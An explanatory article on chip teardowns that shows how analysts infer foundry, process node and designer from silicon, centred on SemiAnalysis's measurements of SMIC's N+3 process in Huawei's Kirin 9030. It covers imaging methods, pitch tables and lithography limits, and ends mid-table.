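# Chip teardowns: identifying the foundry, process node and designer from the silicon

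## What a finished chip records about its making

A chip teardown is the disassembly of an electronic product down to the silicon inside it, to see how it works and how its makers built it. Companies have dissected chips since at least the 1980s, mostly to learn what their rivals were doing. Teardowns of Chinese chips are now also one way for outsiders to learn what China's factories can make without the most advanced chipmaking machines, which the United States and its allies keep out of the country through export controls.

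A typical case starts when a new phone or server goes on sale with an unfamiliar processor inside. The seller will not say which factory made the processor, or gives an answer that outsiders cannot check. The analyst has no production records and no engineer willing to talk, only the product bought in a shop. But the silicon still has the shapes, spacings and materials that the factory's machines gave it, and the analyst tries to use these to identify the machines, the factory and the companies involved.

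### From design file to packaged chip

Making a chip usually involves several companies. A designer, such as Huawei's chip-design arm HiSilicon, decides what the circuit does and how it is arranged on the die, the piece of silicon that carries it. Because a chip can contain billions of transistors, designers use software to assemble most of the circuit from standard cells, which are small ready-made logic blocks of fixed height placed in rows across the die. The result is a layout file, commonly in the GDSII format, which contains a drawing of every layer.

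The designer hands this file to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. TSMC in Taiwan is the largest. SMIC in Shanghai made the Chinese chips that have drawn the most attention. A foundry usually runs several plants, or fabs. For each of its manufacturing processes, it gives customers design rules they must follow, such as how close two wires may run. A finished die's dimensions and materials therefore reflect the foundry's decisions, while the arrangement of its blocks reflects the designer's.

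The masks are made from the layout file. They are plates that each carry the pattern for one printing step. The foundry then builds the circuit on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon with room for a few hundred copies of a phone processor. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project the mask's pattern onto it, wash away part of the film, and etch or deposit material in the gaps. The foundry makes the transistors first, then adds the wiring on top in layers of metal that get coarser towards the surface. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a teardown report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes fourteen wiring layers in the Kirin 9030, a recent Huawei phone processor.

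The fineness of the pattern depends on the wavelength of the light used to print it. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nanometres and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. A single DUV exposure cannot print the most closely spaced lines on a modern chip, so a foundry without EUV, such as SMIC, uses multi-patterning. It can expose the same layer several times through different masks, with each pattern slightly offset from the last. It can also print a line, coat both sides with a thin film and dissolve the line, which leaves two narrow walls in its place. Repeating the process turns two walls into four. Each added step increases the cost and the risk of misaligned layers.

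Finally, a saw cuts the wafer into dies, and the foundry or another company seals them in a protective package of plastic, metal or ceramic with electrical contacts to the outside. One package can hold dies from several makers, so a question about where "the chip" came from has to specify which die. Ahmad and Wagner found that in the Kirin 9030, a stack of memory dies sits above the processor. SMIC made the processor, while the memory in the phones they opened came from Samsung of South Korea in some units and from the Chinese firm CXMT in others.

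### Seven questions in one

The origin of a single die involves at least seven questions: which process made it, which foundry ran that process, in which fab, whose design it is, when it was made, how many like it exist, and how it reached the product. The physical evidence is much stronger for some of these questions than for others, so they should be treated separately, although people tend to conflate them.

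The manufacturing process leaves the best evidence. It determines the spacing of transistors and wires, the materials of each layer and the cross-sectional shape of the features in every die. A manufacturer can scrape the label off a package, but it cannot remove these features from a working chip. However, the die shows the results of the manufacturing steps but not which machines carried them out. Ahmad and Wagner compared the Kirin 9030 with a MediaTek processor made on TSMC's N6 process, which does use EUV. They could distinguish double from quadruple patterning in their cross-sections, but they declined to say which layers, if any, had been printed with EUV light. This limit is awkward for export-control officials, who may care more about the machine than the pattern.

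Analysts infer the foundry from the process. They compare the unknown die with chips of known origin and look for the closest match. This works as long as each process belongs to one company, which may be changing in China. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its two newest 7-nanometre-class processes, N+2 and N+3, to the rival group Hua Hong at the government's direction. If they are right, a die with every feature of N+3 could in future come from a Hua Hong plant.

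Identifying the individual fab is harder still. A foundry that runs one process in two plants wants their output to be interchangeable so that it can move customers' orders between them. Any remaining differences are likely to be small, and an outsider would need samples known to come from each plant to recognise them. An agreement that restricted one particular fab would therefore be harder to check from the silicon than one that restricted a company or a type of process.

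The die holds good evidence of who designed it, above all in the floorplan, the arrangement of processor cores, memory and other blocks. Chips often carry plain labels too. The Samsung memory dies in the Kirin 9030 are marked SEC. Huawei's newest phone processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, was marked "HiSilicon" and "2035" on the top of its package when it was displayed in 2026, according to the Russian-language report *Первый чип Huawei с технологией LogicFolding* (2026). A designer's name does not show which foundry made the chip, though. TSMC made HiSilicon's leading chips until late 2020, when export controls ended the arrangement, and SMIC made the Kirin 9000S that followed in 2023.

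A die reveals little about when it was made beyond the earliest possible date, since it cannot be older than the process that made it. Ahmad and Wagner identified the Samsung memory, for example, as the product of a process that has shipped in volume only since 2022, so Huawei is unlikely to have been using up old stock. The package can give a closer date. The CXMT memory package they opened was marked week 45 of 2025 (early November), so that processor-and-memory stack was assembled no earlier than then, though the processor die underneath could have been months older.

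Such marks can be misleading. Many manufacturers print a four-digit date code, with two digits for the year and two for the week. Read that way, the "2035" on the Kirin 9050 Pro would mean late August 2020, six years before Global Times' *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026) reported the launch. The number is therefore either not a date or a false one. An analyst who trusted it would have dated a new product to the last weeks of Huawei's business with TSMC.

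A single die doesn't show how many copies were made, because the ten-thousandth looks like the tenth. Some chips contain an electronic serial number, but an outsider may be unable to read or interpret it. Analysts have to estimate volume from other evidence, such as product sales and equipment purchases. The silicon also doesn't show how a chip reached its buyer. A teardown can establish that a Huawei phone contains Samsung memory, but it takes invoices and shipping records to determine who sold the memory to Huawei and whether it passed through a distributor in a third country.

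### Why a node name is not a measurement

Press reports usually identify a chip's process by a node name, such as "7 nm". WikiChip's *Technology Node* defines a process node as a specific manufacturing process together with its design rules. The number in the name was once a length but no longer is. According to Samuel Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense*, in *IEEE Spectrum*, the number stood for two dimensions that were about equal through the 1970s and 1980s: the length of a transistor's gate, the electrode that switches it on and off, and half the distance from one wire to the next. Each generation shrank both by about 30 percent, so the same circuit took up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

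In the mid-1990s the two dimensions diverged, because chipmakers shortened the gates faster than they shrank everything else. Transistors of the 130-nanometre node had 70-nanometre gates. By 2011 gates were longer than the node name implied. Intel's 22-nanometre process had gates 26 nanometres long, a wire half-pitch of 40 nanometres and fins (the thin upright ridges of silicon that form the transistor) 8 nanometres wide. No fixed correction could therefore convert node names into gate lengths. Paolo Gargini, a veteran of Intel who led the industry's effort to forecast future nodes, told Moore that the number had by then "absolutely no meaning".

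Process names are also unreliable for comparing companies. SMIC has three successive processes, N+1, N+2 and N+3, all classed as 7-nanometre. The closest wires in N+3 are 32.5 nanometres apart, centre to centre, compared with 36 nanometres in the processors Intel currently ships from its 18A process, whose name suggests 1.8 nanometres. James (2026) made this comparison the headline of an article for the technology site Tom's Hardware, *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*. Ahmad and Wagner, who made the measurement, rightly call the comparison cherry-picked, because it covers only one layer and, by their estimate, Intel's process packs transistors far more densely.

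Analysts measure pitches, the distances at which features repeat. The two most important are the gate pitch, from the centre of one transistor gate to the centre of the next, and the metal pitch, from one wire to the next in the same layer. Moore explains that their product is a good estimate of the smallest area a transistor can occupy. Gargini proposed replacing node names with these two pitches and the number of stacked transistor layers, or tiers. "5 nm" would become G48M36T1, meaning a gate pitch of 48 nanometres, a metal pitch of 36 nanometres and one tier.

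The industry did not readily agree. Michael Mayberry, then Intel's chief technology officer, objected that customers also care about qualities such as performance, which no single number can capture. That objection is fair when judging which process is better, but attribution only requires a physical property of the die that a second laboratory can measure again. A pitch meets that requirement whether or not it predicts how fast the chip runs.

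Another candidate is transistor density. EEJournal's *no more nanometers* reproduces the abstract of a 2020 paper that calls the gate-length yardstick "all but obsolete" and proposes density in its place. But density depends on how one counts. Ahmad and Wagner put SMIC's N+3 at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, from a weighted average of two common logic cells. Global Times, citing the *People's Daily*, gave about 155 million for the Kirin 9030 Pro, a chip made on that process, and 238 million for its successor, a rise of roughly 55 percent. *Первый чип Huawei с технологией LogicFolding* puts the rise for the same successor at 28 percent. The successor also stacks two dies, and a count per unit of package area includes the transistors on both. Each figure may be correct for its own method of counting, but an analyst cannot compare them without knowing those methods. Pitch measurements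 leave much less room for such disagreement.

### Who opens chips, and for whom

The best-known commercial laboratory is TechInsights of Ottawa. Ottawa Business Journal's *Intelligent move* traces its roots to the 1980s, when a local company, MOSAID, began taking memory chips apart. Mergr's *TechInsights Overview* dates the firm itself to 1989, names the private equity investors CVC and Oakley as its owners, and mentions proof of patent infringement as a main use of its work. A patent holder who suspects a rival of copying a transistor structure needs a picture of that structure in the rival's product. Nenni (2023), in *TechInsights Wiki*, lists the customers as chip manufacturers, firms that license out intellectual property, investors and government agencies. TechInsights also advertises "Regulatory Understanding" alongside reverse engineering and cost analysis.

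SemiAnalysis became a competitor to TechInsights in June 2026, when it published the Kirin 9030 report, the first public work from its new laboratory in Oregon. The laboratory sells custom teardowns, mainly of data-centre hardware. In the same report, SemiAnalysis claimed that TechInsights was up for sale and had spent too little on equipment. These claims come from a rival, and nobody has officially confirmed the sale, according to a Tom's Hardware article reposted by SoylentNews. A second laboratory is useful whether or not the claims are true, because two firms with separate instruments can check each other's findings on the same chip.

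Independent photographers also strip chips and publish pictures of the dies. SemiAnalysis had not opened a Kirin 9020, the predecessor of the 9030, so it used images from a photographer who goes by the name Kurnal. Failure-analysis laboratories, which find out why chips broke, use many of the same microscopes and the same methods of cutting and polishing. Fyrbiak, Strauß and colleagues (2019), in *Hardware Reverse Engineering*, also list detecting counterfeits and malicious circuits among the legitimate uses of reverse engineering, and note that many countries allow the analysis of competitors' products as long as it violates no patent or copyright.

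The extent of governments' own work is harder to see. *SoK*, a survey of 187 academic papers by Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), lists government agencies, defence contractors and specialised companies as the main stakeholders in the field, and puts the cost of equipment in the millions of dollars. The survey covers the recovery of a chip's complete circuit diagram, which is a more ambitious task than attribution. An analyst who only wants to identify the process can do so with a few slices and a photograph of the die. Most of the surveyed papers that disclose a node study chips between 180 and 28 nanometres, generations that entered production between 1999 and 2010, and only four study the fin-type transistors that SMIC's 7-nanometre processes use.

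The skill to examine a current chip is therefore found mostly in private firms and in agencies that publish little. Karadağ and colleagues point out that a government agency that hires a contractor cannot verify the result independently, because the tools and data are proprietary.

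## Obtaining a chip, opening it and imaging it

### Buying the specimen

How hard a chip is to obtain depends on who normally buys it. Phone chips are easy to obtain because anyone can buy a phone at a consumer price, and a laboratory that ruins the first can buy another. Buying several also guards against assuming that every unit has the same parts. Ahmad and Wagner would have missed one of the phone's two memory suppliers if they had opened only one Kirin 9030 phone.

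Data-centre accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models, are harder to get. Manufacturers sell them on cards or in complete servers, mostly to large companies that have little reason to part with them. TechInsights bought an Atlas 300T A2, a card that carries Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator. According to heise online's *Surprise*, neither the card nor the chip had official documentation, and Huawei denied ever putting the 910B on the market, although it had reportedly been selling such systems to Chinese cloud operators such as Baidu since 2022. A laboratory that wants a card like this needs an owner or a middleman willing to sell, and may then be unable to document where the card has been, which matters if the finding has to serve as evidence.

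On 9 October 2025 China made such purchases riskier when its commerce ministry put 14 foreign entities, including TechInsights and its branches, on its "unreliable entity list". According to Xinhua's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list* (2025), a report from the state news agency, the listed entities may not engage in import or export activities related to China or make new investments there. Organisations and individuals in China may not do business or cooperate with them, and in particular may not send them data or sensitive information. Earlier listings had relied mainly on the trade and investment bans, according to CISTEC's *中国が米国の防衛関連企業やカナダの調査会社(日本子会社含む)等14社を信頼できないエンティティリストに追加* (2025), a note from a Japanese export-control centre. The added ban on business and cooperation suits a research firm, which depends on buying products and getting information from others.

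The ministry, MOFCOM, accused the listed entities of military-technical cooperation with Taiwan, "egregious statements concerning China" and helping foreign governments to suppress Chinese companies. It did not say which accusation applied to TechInsights. MLex's *China blacklists Canada's TechInsights after Huawei chip teardown reports* (2025) points to the timing, as the firm had just published its teardown of the Ascend 910C, then Huawei's newest AI chip. China eased some of its countermeasures on 5 November 2025, but Akin's *New Updates for 05-Nov-2025* (2025), a law firm's bulletin, describes relief only for US entities listed that March and April. TechInsights is Canadian and was listed in October. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a database of trade measures, shows no revocation date for the October listing.

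The ban on dealings probably has a small effect on teardowns of phones and a larger one on teardowns of accelerators. It binds people in China, so a reseller elsewhere can still sell TechInsights a Huawei phone. It also applies only to the companies on the list, and SemiAnalysis published its Kirin 9030 teardown eight months later. But a dealer in China who supplies TechInsights with a server card now breaks Chinese rules, and the ministry could also list another laboratory.

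### Examining the closed package

The laboratory first photographs the package and copies its markings, because opening it will destroy them. The markings often include part numbers as well as date codes. The CXMT memory in the Kirin 9030, for example, was marked CXDD7JEDM. An analyst who can match a part number to a manufacturer's catalogue knows what the silicon inside should look like and can check it against that description.

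Analysts then X-ray the unopened package to see inside it. In X-ray computed tomography (CT), the specimen turns in a beam while a detector records its shadow from many angles, and a computer combines the shadows into a three-dimensional image. Analysts can count the dies, measure them and see where they connect, and so work out where it is safe to cut. Ahmad and Wagner inferred the size of the CXMT memory dies this way. The size was consistent with a storage density of about 0.3 gibibits per square millimetre, the known figure for the company's G4 process, so they had a clue to the process before cutting anything.

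A CT scan leaves the specimen intact and usually takes hours at most, but its resolution is limited. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026), a paper on a faster laboratory X-ray instrument, reports that commercial machines typically resolve details of 300 to 1,000 nanometres. That is fine enough for solder joints, and perhaps for the top two of the Kirin 9030's fourteen wiring layers, where the wires repeat every 1,920 and 4,600 nanometres. It is far too coarse for the lowest layer, where they repeat every 32.5 nanometres.

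### Removing the package

Most packages are plastic, and laboratories usually dissolve them with acid. The circuit survives because a layer of silicon dioxide, essentially glass, typically seals the front of the die. Fyrbiak and colleagues explain that the back is plain silicon, thick enough to withstand careful treatment. A plasma, a chemically reactive ionised gas, can also remove the plastic, more slowly but with less risk to the metal. Some packages have a cover that laboratories can remove mechanically. Karadağ and colleagues report that a laboratory can mill away a metal lid shared by several dies. TechInsights ground down the processor on its Atlas card.

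Opening a phone processor takes an extra step because the memory sits on top of it. In the Kirin 9030, solder bumps join the memory package to a thin wiring board above the processor, and a hardened resin fills the gaps between the bumps. The analyst has to lift off the memory and then free the processor from the board beneath it. The processor is also mounted face down, as is usual in modern phones, so opening the package from above exposes only the blank back of the die and not the wiring on the other side.

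### What an optical microscope can show

Once the die is exposed, the analyst can photograph it through an ordinary optical microscope, the cheapest instrument in the laboratory and the quickest to use. In the photograph, called a die shot, the analyst can pick out processor cores and blocks of memory. The analyst can also use the microscope to read the letters and codes that companies print in the metal, which help to trace the designer.

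Upper layers of metal wiring cover the blocks, so analysts usually strip most of the metal before taking the picture. They then cannot use that part of the die to study the wiring. They can also photograph an intact die from behind in near-infrared light, which passes through silicon, but the longer wavelength gives a blurrier image.

However good the lens, an optical microscope cannot resolve the finest features. Light spreads as it passes through a lens, so two lines that are too close together merge into one. The smallest spacing that a microscope can separate is approximately

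d = λ / (2 × NA),

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. Green light has a wavelength of about 550 nanometres, and a good lens working in air has an NA of about 0.95, so d is about 290 nanometres. Oil between lens and specimen can raise the NA to about 1.4 and bring d down to roughly 200. In the Kirin 9030's lowest wiring layer, nine wires fit into 290 nanometres, and the microscope shows them as an even patch of colour. The same physics prevents a foundry from printing these wires in a single DUV exposure.

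The blocks of a floorplan are far larger than the microscope's limit. In the Kirin 9030, a 128-kibibyte array of the cache shared by the whole chip covers 0.0392 square millimetres. If it were square, each side would be about 200 micrometres long, nearly 700 times that limit. Ahmad and Wagner could therefore count 24 arrays in each bank of this cache, compared with 16 in the Kirin 9020, and measure how much each array had shrunk. They could not see any changes to the internal design of the smallest processor cores, although performance tests suggested there were some.

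### Stripping the layers and scanning them

To see the circuit itself, the laboratory removes the layers one at a time and images each as it appears. The three main methods are dissolving the material with liquid chemicals, polishing it mechanically, and dry etching it with ions, plasma or reactive gases. Most laboratories combine them because a chip's metals, insulators and silicon respond differently to each method.

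The difficulty is keeping the surface flat. The Kirin 9030 die has an area of about 140 square millimetres, or almost 12 millimetres across if square, while its lowest wiring layers are only tens of nanometres thick. If one corner wears away slightly faster than the rest, the analyst will reach the next layer there while the current one still covers the middle. Karadağ and colleagues describe how residue can obscure a layer and over-etching can destroy part of it. To stop in time, analysts check their progress with a microscope or watch for changes in the light that the material gives off. Fyrbiak and colleagues warn that a single scratch from a speck of dust can ruin a sample. They also note that an analyst who knows which region matters can keep only that region flat.

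A scanning electron microscope (SEM) takes the pictures by sweeping a narrow beam of electrons across the surface and recording the electrons that come back from each point. Electrons that bounce back from atoms in the chip reveal differences in material, so analysts use them to tell metal wires from insulation. Electrons that the beam knocks out of the surface show its relief and are better for imaging transistor gates. A good SEM can resolve details of about a nanometre, hundreds of times finer than an optical microscope can.

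Imaging in that much detail is slow. Wilson, Asadizanjani and colleagues (2020), in *Histogram-based Auto Segmentation*, imaged a smart-card chip in tiles of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels, at 10 microseconds per pixel. Each tile was about 150 micrometres wide, so a pixel covered 37 nanometres and a tile took just under three minutes. At those settings, one layer of a die the size of the Kirin 9030 would need about 6,200 tiles and 12 days of continuous scanning, not counting the overlap needed to stitch the tiles together. Each pixel would still be wider than the spacing of the closest wires. With 4-nanometre pixels, which could show those wires, the same layer would take nearly three years. Scanning faster or using several microscopes in parallel would shorten this, though faster scans produce noisier images.

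Attribution rarely requires scanning whole layers, because transistors and wires made with a given manufacturing process have the same few spacings all over the die. A small area is often enough, and it is best viewed in cross-section.

### Cutting a slice

A cross-section exposes all the layers at once, from the transistors to the top of the wiring. For a coarse cross-section, the laboratory cuts or polishes through the die and images the exposed edge in an SEM. For finer work it uses a focused ion beam, whose heavy ions, usually gallium, knock atoms out of the surface where the beam hits. The operator digs a trench on each side of the chosen spot, leaving a thin wall between them, then lifts the wall out and thins it further.

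The finished slice is typically less than 100 nanometres thick, thin enough for electrons to pass through. A transmission electron microscope (TEM) forms an image from those electrons and can resolve a fraction of a nanometre. Preparing and imaging one slice usually takes hours. Ahmad and Wagner used TEM images of the Kirin 9030 to estimate the radius of the rounded tops of its transistor fins at about 2 nanometres, against 2.8 in the comparison chip from TSMC.

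One slice is not enough because it clearly shows only the features that run across it. Wires in neighbouring layers of these chips run at right angles, so a slice that shows one layer's wires end-on shows the next layer's from the side. Ahmad and Wagner therefore cut in two directions. They measured the spacing of the even-numbered wiring layers from slices across the fins, and that of the odd-numbered layers from slices across the gates.

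The operator also has to cut in the right place. Ahmad and Wagner aimed one cut at the logic of the Kirin 9030's graphics processor and were surprised to find three fins of one electrical type and five of the other in each row. To find out why, they used energy-dispersive X-ray spectroscopy (EDS), which identifies the chemical elements in a specimen. When the microscope's beam knocks an inner electron out of an atom, an outer electron drops into its place, and the atom can emit an X-ray whose energy depends on the element. A detector sorts these X-rays by energy to map where each element lies. The map showed that the cut had missed the logic and landed in a block of memory beside it. Without that check, they might have reported a type of logic cell that SMIC does not make.

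EDS can use the same slice as the TEM, so it needs no extra specimen. It is slower than taking an ordinary image because only a small share of the beam's electrons produce a useful X-ray. It can locate elements to within a few nanometres in a thin slice. In a solid piece of chip, the beam spreads out below the surface and the X-rays can come from a region up to about a micrometre across, so the signal mixes several layers.

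### How many dies, and how much of each

Several of these steps exclude one another. Removing a die's wiring to photograph its floorplan prevents a full cross-section at the same place. Karadağ and colleagues describe first cutting through one die to learn the thickness and material of each layer, then using that information to strip another. Recovering a whole circuit without errors takes several more dies, since every step can fail and none can be undone.

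Attribution needs fewer dies. One for the photograph and one for the slices are enough if nothing goes wrong, and a third is a sensible reserve. A laboratory with only one die can cut the slices from a small area before stripping the rest, but then a mistake may leave nothing usable. Getting three dies of a phone chip takes three phones, but the laboratory may not be able to get three of an accelerator that took months to find.

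The slices sample very little of the die. The narrowest images Ahmad and Wagner publish are 321 nanometres wide and show five or six transistor gates. The widest, which shows the wiring stack, is 4.59 micrometres wide, about 1/2,600 of the width of the die, which is almost 12 millimetres. If the slice was 100 nanometres thick, the image represents roughly one part in 300 million of the die's area.

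A handful of cuts can be enough to identify a process, because its distinguishing features repeat across the die, but they cannot show that something is absent elsewhere. Ahmad and Wagner found one type of logic cell in all three kinds of processor core in the Kirin 9030, and inferred that SMIC offers its customers less choice than TSMC. That is plausible, but a second type could exist in a block they did not cut. They caution that the middle wiring layers may have other spacings in areas they did not sample, and that the smallest dimensions, "measured from a handful of cuts", are approximate.

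### X-ray imaging without cutting

An X-ray method with the resolution of an electron microscope would remove most of these difficulties, and ptychography comes close. X-rays have far shorter wavelengths than visible light, but lenses for them are poor, so ptychography does without an image-forming lens. A laser-like X-ray beam illuminates a small spot on the specimen, and a detector some metres behind it records the pattern of scattered X-rays. The beam then moves to a spot that overlaps the first, and so on across the specimen. Because each part of the specimen contributes to several patterns, a computer can work out the one image consistent with all of them. Repeating the scan from many angles produces a three-dimensional map.

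The main results on chips come from the Swiss Light Source, a synchrotron, which is a ring-shaped particle accelerator the size of a large building that produces very intense X-rays. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* (2022) reports that a team there imaged an Intel chip made with 22-nanometre technology in 2017, at a resolution of 14.6 nanometres. The region was 10 micrometres across, according to *SLS-2*, a description of the synchrotron's planned upgrade. In 2024 researchers reached 4 nanometres on a commercial chip of the 7-nanometre generation. Data collection took 40 hours, according to Fattaruso's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*, and the reported speed was 14,000 resolution elements a second. If each element was a cube 4 nanometres on a side, the whole scan covered about 130 cubic micrometres, or a cube about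 5 micrometres across.

Other groups have focused on speed. Batey, Rau and Cipiccia (2022), in *High-speed X-ray ptychographic tomography*, scanned a cube 20 micrometres on a side in under three hours at Diamond Light Source, a British synchrotron. Scanning the same volume at 4-nanometre resolution would take longer. A brighter beam would help more. The Swiss upgrade was designed to increase the useful part of the beam about fortyfold, and Fattaruso writes that this could in theory cut the 40-hour scan to one hour.

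A map of a region 5 micrometres across at 4-nanometre resolution would be more than enough to measure the spacings of a 7-nanometre process, and it would show them in every direction at once. But ptychography has not replaced cutting, mainly because synchrotrons are hard to access. A commercial laboratory can own an electron microscope and use it the day a phone arrives, but it has to apply for time on a synchrotron. The world has only a few dozen synchrotrons, and most lack a suitable instrument.

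To reach the highest resolutions with ptychography, researchers cut a tiny pillar out of the chip, usually with a focused ion beam, so that the X-rays can pass through it from all sides. The scan leaves the pillar intact, but cutting it out destroys the surrounding die, so the method is not entirely non-destructive. A variant called laminography tilts the chip so that it can stay flat and in one piece. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) cites a resolution of 19 nanometres for it. In that paper's own experiment, on a chip made with 16-nanometre technology, a dense data set took 2,000 separate scans of about 200 exposures each. At a tenth of a second per exposure, that is 11 hours, not counting time spent moving the chip. Even at 4 nanometres, ptychography is coarser than a TEM and identifies elements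 less directly than EDS.

Both papers with "ptycho" in their titles present methods meant to reduce the number of scans by training a neural network to fill in what is missing. The 2022 method explicitly uses prior knowledge of what such objects usually look like. That is reasonable when a manufacturer inspects its own product. It is riskier in attribution, because the network may smooth over the differences from the usual pattern that the analyst needs to notice in an unfamiliar chip.

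X-ray instruments small enough for a commercial laboratory are also improving, from a much lower starting point. Levine, Alpert and colleagues (2023), in *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging*, mapped part of a chip made on a 130-nanometre process without cutting the region out. The 2026 paper on the faster detector shows 160-nanometre features in a chip and reports that the instrument's previous detector took about 240 hours to scan the same region. Those features are five times as large as the spacing between the closest wires in a Kirin 9030.

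## Measuring the process node

After imaging the slices, the analyst measures the repeating distances in them and compares these with a known process. Ahmad and Wagner took these measurements from the Kirin 9030 and, for comparison, from MediaTek's Helio G99, which TSMC makes on its N6 process. The G99 is a cheap chip with about a fifth of the Kirin's area, but the comparison is still fair because chips made on the same process have much the same spacings in their lowest layers.

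### The dimensions of two chips

An analyst measures a pitch by dividing the distance across several neighbouring features by the number of gaps between them. With four gaps, a 2-nanometre error in locating the two ends becomes an error of half a nanometre in the pitch. The table gives the results in nanometres, except in the last three rows. A dagger marks a value calculated from the percentages and ratios that Ahmad and Wagner give. For example, they report that N+3's gate pitch is 9.5 percent smaller than N+2's. N+3's is 57 nanometres, so N+2's must be about 57 / 0.905 = 63 nanometres.

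| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 (Kirin 9030) | TSMC N6 (Helio G99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63† | 57 | 57 |
| Cell height | 252 | 228 | 240 |
| Fin pitch | – | 30–32 | 34 |
| M0 pitch | 40† | 32.5 | about 40 |
| M1 pitch | 42† | 38 | 57† |
| M2 pitch | 42† | 40 | about 40 (measured 43) |
| M3 pitch | 44 | 44 | about 40 |
| Six-transistor memory cell, µm² | 0.032† | 0.026 (estimate) | slightly larger than N+3's |
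| Eight-transistor memory cell, µm² | – | 0.0463 | – |
| Logic density, million transistors per mm² | 93† | 113.4 | 107.7 |

Both chips have a gate pitch of 57 nanometres, but their M1 pitches easily distinguish them. SMIC fits three M1 wires into two gate pitches, giving an M1 pitch of 38 nanometres (57 × 2/3), while TSMC fits one wire per gate. N+2 has the same three-to-two ratio as N+3. A ratio is also a safer measurement than a length, because an error in the microscope's scale changes both lengths by the same factor and cancels out.

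The M0 pitch is small because SMIC runs five narrow wires between the power lines at the top and bottom of each cell, where N+2 and N6 have four. The power lines are 55 nanometres wide and the narrow wires average about 22.75, which leaves gaps of 9.75. Five wires, six gaps and half a power line at each edge add up to 227 nanometres, close to the separately measured cell height of 228, so these measurements are unlikely to be far wrong.

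Some differences are in shape rather than spacing. Ahmad and Wagner found that N+3's fins are about 9.5 times as tall as they are wide, compared with 7.8 times for N6. SMIC also places the electrical contact to each gate directly above the working part of the transistor, which saves height, while TSMC places it to one side.

Another measurement comes from the cells of a chip's fast internal memory, or SRAM. These usually store each bit in six transistors, though some blocks use eight to make reading more reliable. Ahmad and Wagner measured an eight-transistor cell 406 nanometres high. Its stated area implies a width of two gate pitches, or 114 nanometres (406 nm × 114 nm ≈ 0.0463 square micrometres). They did not cut through the six-transistor cell used in the largest caches, so its area of 0.026 square micrometres is an estimate.

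An ordinary photograph of the die can check part of this. The 128-kibibyte cache arrays shrank by 18 percent, from 0.0477 square millimetres in the Kirin 9020, an N+2 chip, to 0.0392 in the Kirin 9030. Gate pitch multiplied by cell height also fell by 18 percent, from 15,876 square nanometres for N+2 to 12,996 for N+3. An optical microscope was therefore enough to show that the process had changed, and by roughly how much.

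### From lengths to a density

Analysts often combine these lengths into a single density figure. The usual formula comes from Mark Bohr, then Intel's director of process architecture. *Let's clear up the node naming mess* proposes a weighted average of the transistor densities of two common standard cells. One is a two-input NAND gate, a very small logic cell with four transistors. The other is a scan flip-flop, a larger cell that stores one bit and includes circuitry for testing. Bohr rejected dividing a chip's transistor count by its area because the result depends on design choices, such as how much cache the chip includes.

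density = 0.6 × (NAND transistors / NAND area) + 0.4 × (flip-flop transistors / flip-flop area)

The weights reflect the mix of small and large cells in a typical design. Bohr wanted foundries to publish this figure and noted that reverse-engineering firms could check it. He recommended reporting memory cell size separately because the share of memory varies widely between chips.

The area of a standard cell is its height times its width, and its width is a whole number of gate pitches. N+3 and N6 have the same gate pitch, so if their cells are the same number of pitches wide, only height can make their areas differ. The ratio of their densities should then be the inverse of the ratio of their cell heights. The density ratio is 113.4 / 107.7 = 1.053, and the inverse height ratio is 240 / 228 = 1.053.

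The density figures seem to be calculated from the same heights, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. A NAND gate in a modern process is normally three gate pitches wide. At N+3's dimensions it covers 3 × 57 × 228 = 38,988 square nanometres, which gives 102.6 million transistors per square millimetre. For the average to reach 113.4 million, the flip-flop must have a density of 129.6 million, which is the value for 32 transistors in a cell 19 gate pitches wide. The same two widths reproduce the figure for N6 and the 137.8 million that Ahmad and Wagner project for a possible successor, N+4, so they apparently assumed the same cell widths for every process. The density is a useful summary of gate pitch and cell height, but it adds no independent evidence about where a chip came from.

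Nobody can work backwards from a density to the lengths either. In *Kirin 9030*, a SemiWiki forum thread, Chen (2025) traced a rumoured N+3 density of 125 million to a post on the Chinese site Weibo. Another participant guessed that N+3 would have a gate pitch of 54 nanometres, a cell height of 220 nanometres and an M0 pitch of 40 nanometres. The first two lengths give a density of about 124 million, but when a laboratory opened the chip, all three proved wrong, the M0 pitch by almost a quarter.

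### Working out how SMIC printed the lines

The pitches also help to show how the foundry made the pattern, because there is a limit to how closely a machine can print lines in one exposure. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, expresses the limit as

CD = k1 × λ / NA,

where CD is the width of the smallest printable feature, and λ and NA are again the wavelength and the numerical aperture. The factor k1 covers everything else in the printing process and cannot fall below 0.25. A pitch covers one line and one gap, so the smallest pitch is twice CD, or λ / (2 × NA). This is the same limit that stops an optical microscope from separating two wires.

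The best DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*, have a numerical aperture of 1.35. An aperture above 1 is possible because water fills the space between the lens and the wafer. The smallest pitch they can print in one exposure is therefore 193 / (2 × 1.35) = 71.5 nanometres. An ASML machine described in Laser Focus World's *Production optical lithography equipment accomplishes the seemingly impossible* (2008) comes close, resolving 38 nanometres in one exposure, a pitch of 76 nanometres.

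Ahmad and Wagner measured a pitch of 80 to 82 nanometres in the Kirin 9030's middle wiring layers (M4 to M6), which is about as fine as a foundry can print without repeating any steps. Everything below those layers is finer and needs multi-patterning. Turning each printed line into two lets the foundry print at twice the final pitch, and turning it into four lets it print at four times the final pitch.

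| Feature in N+3 | Final pitch (nm) | Printed pitch if doubled | Printed pitch if quadrupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | 57 | 114 | 228 |
| M3 | 44 | 88 | 176 |
| M2 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| M1 | 38 | 76 | 152 |
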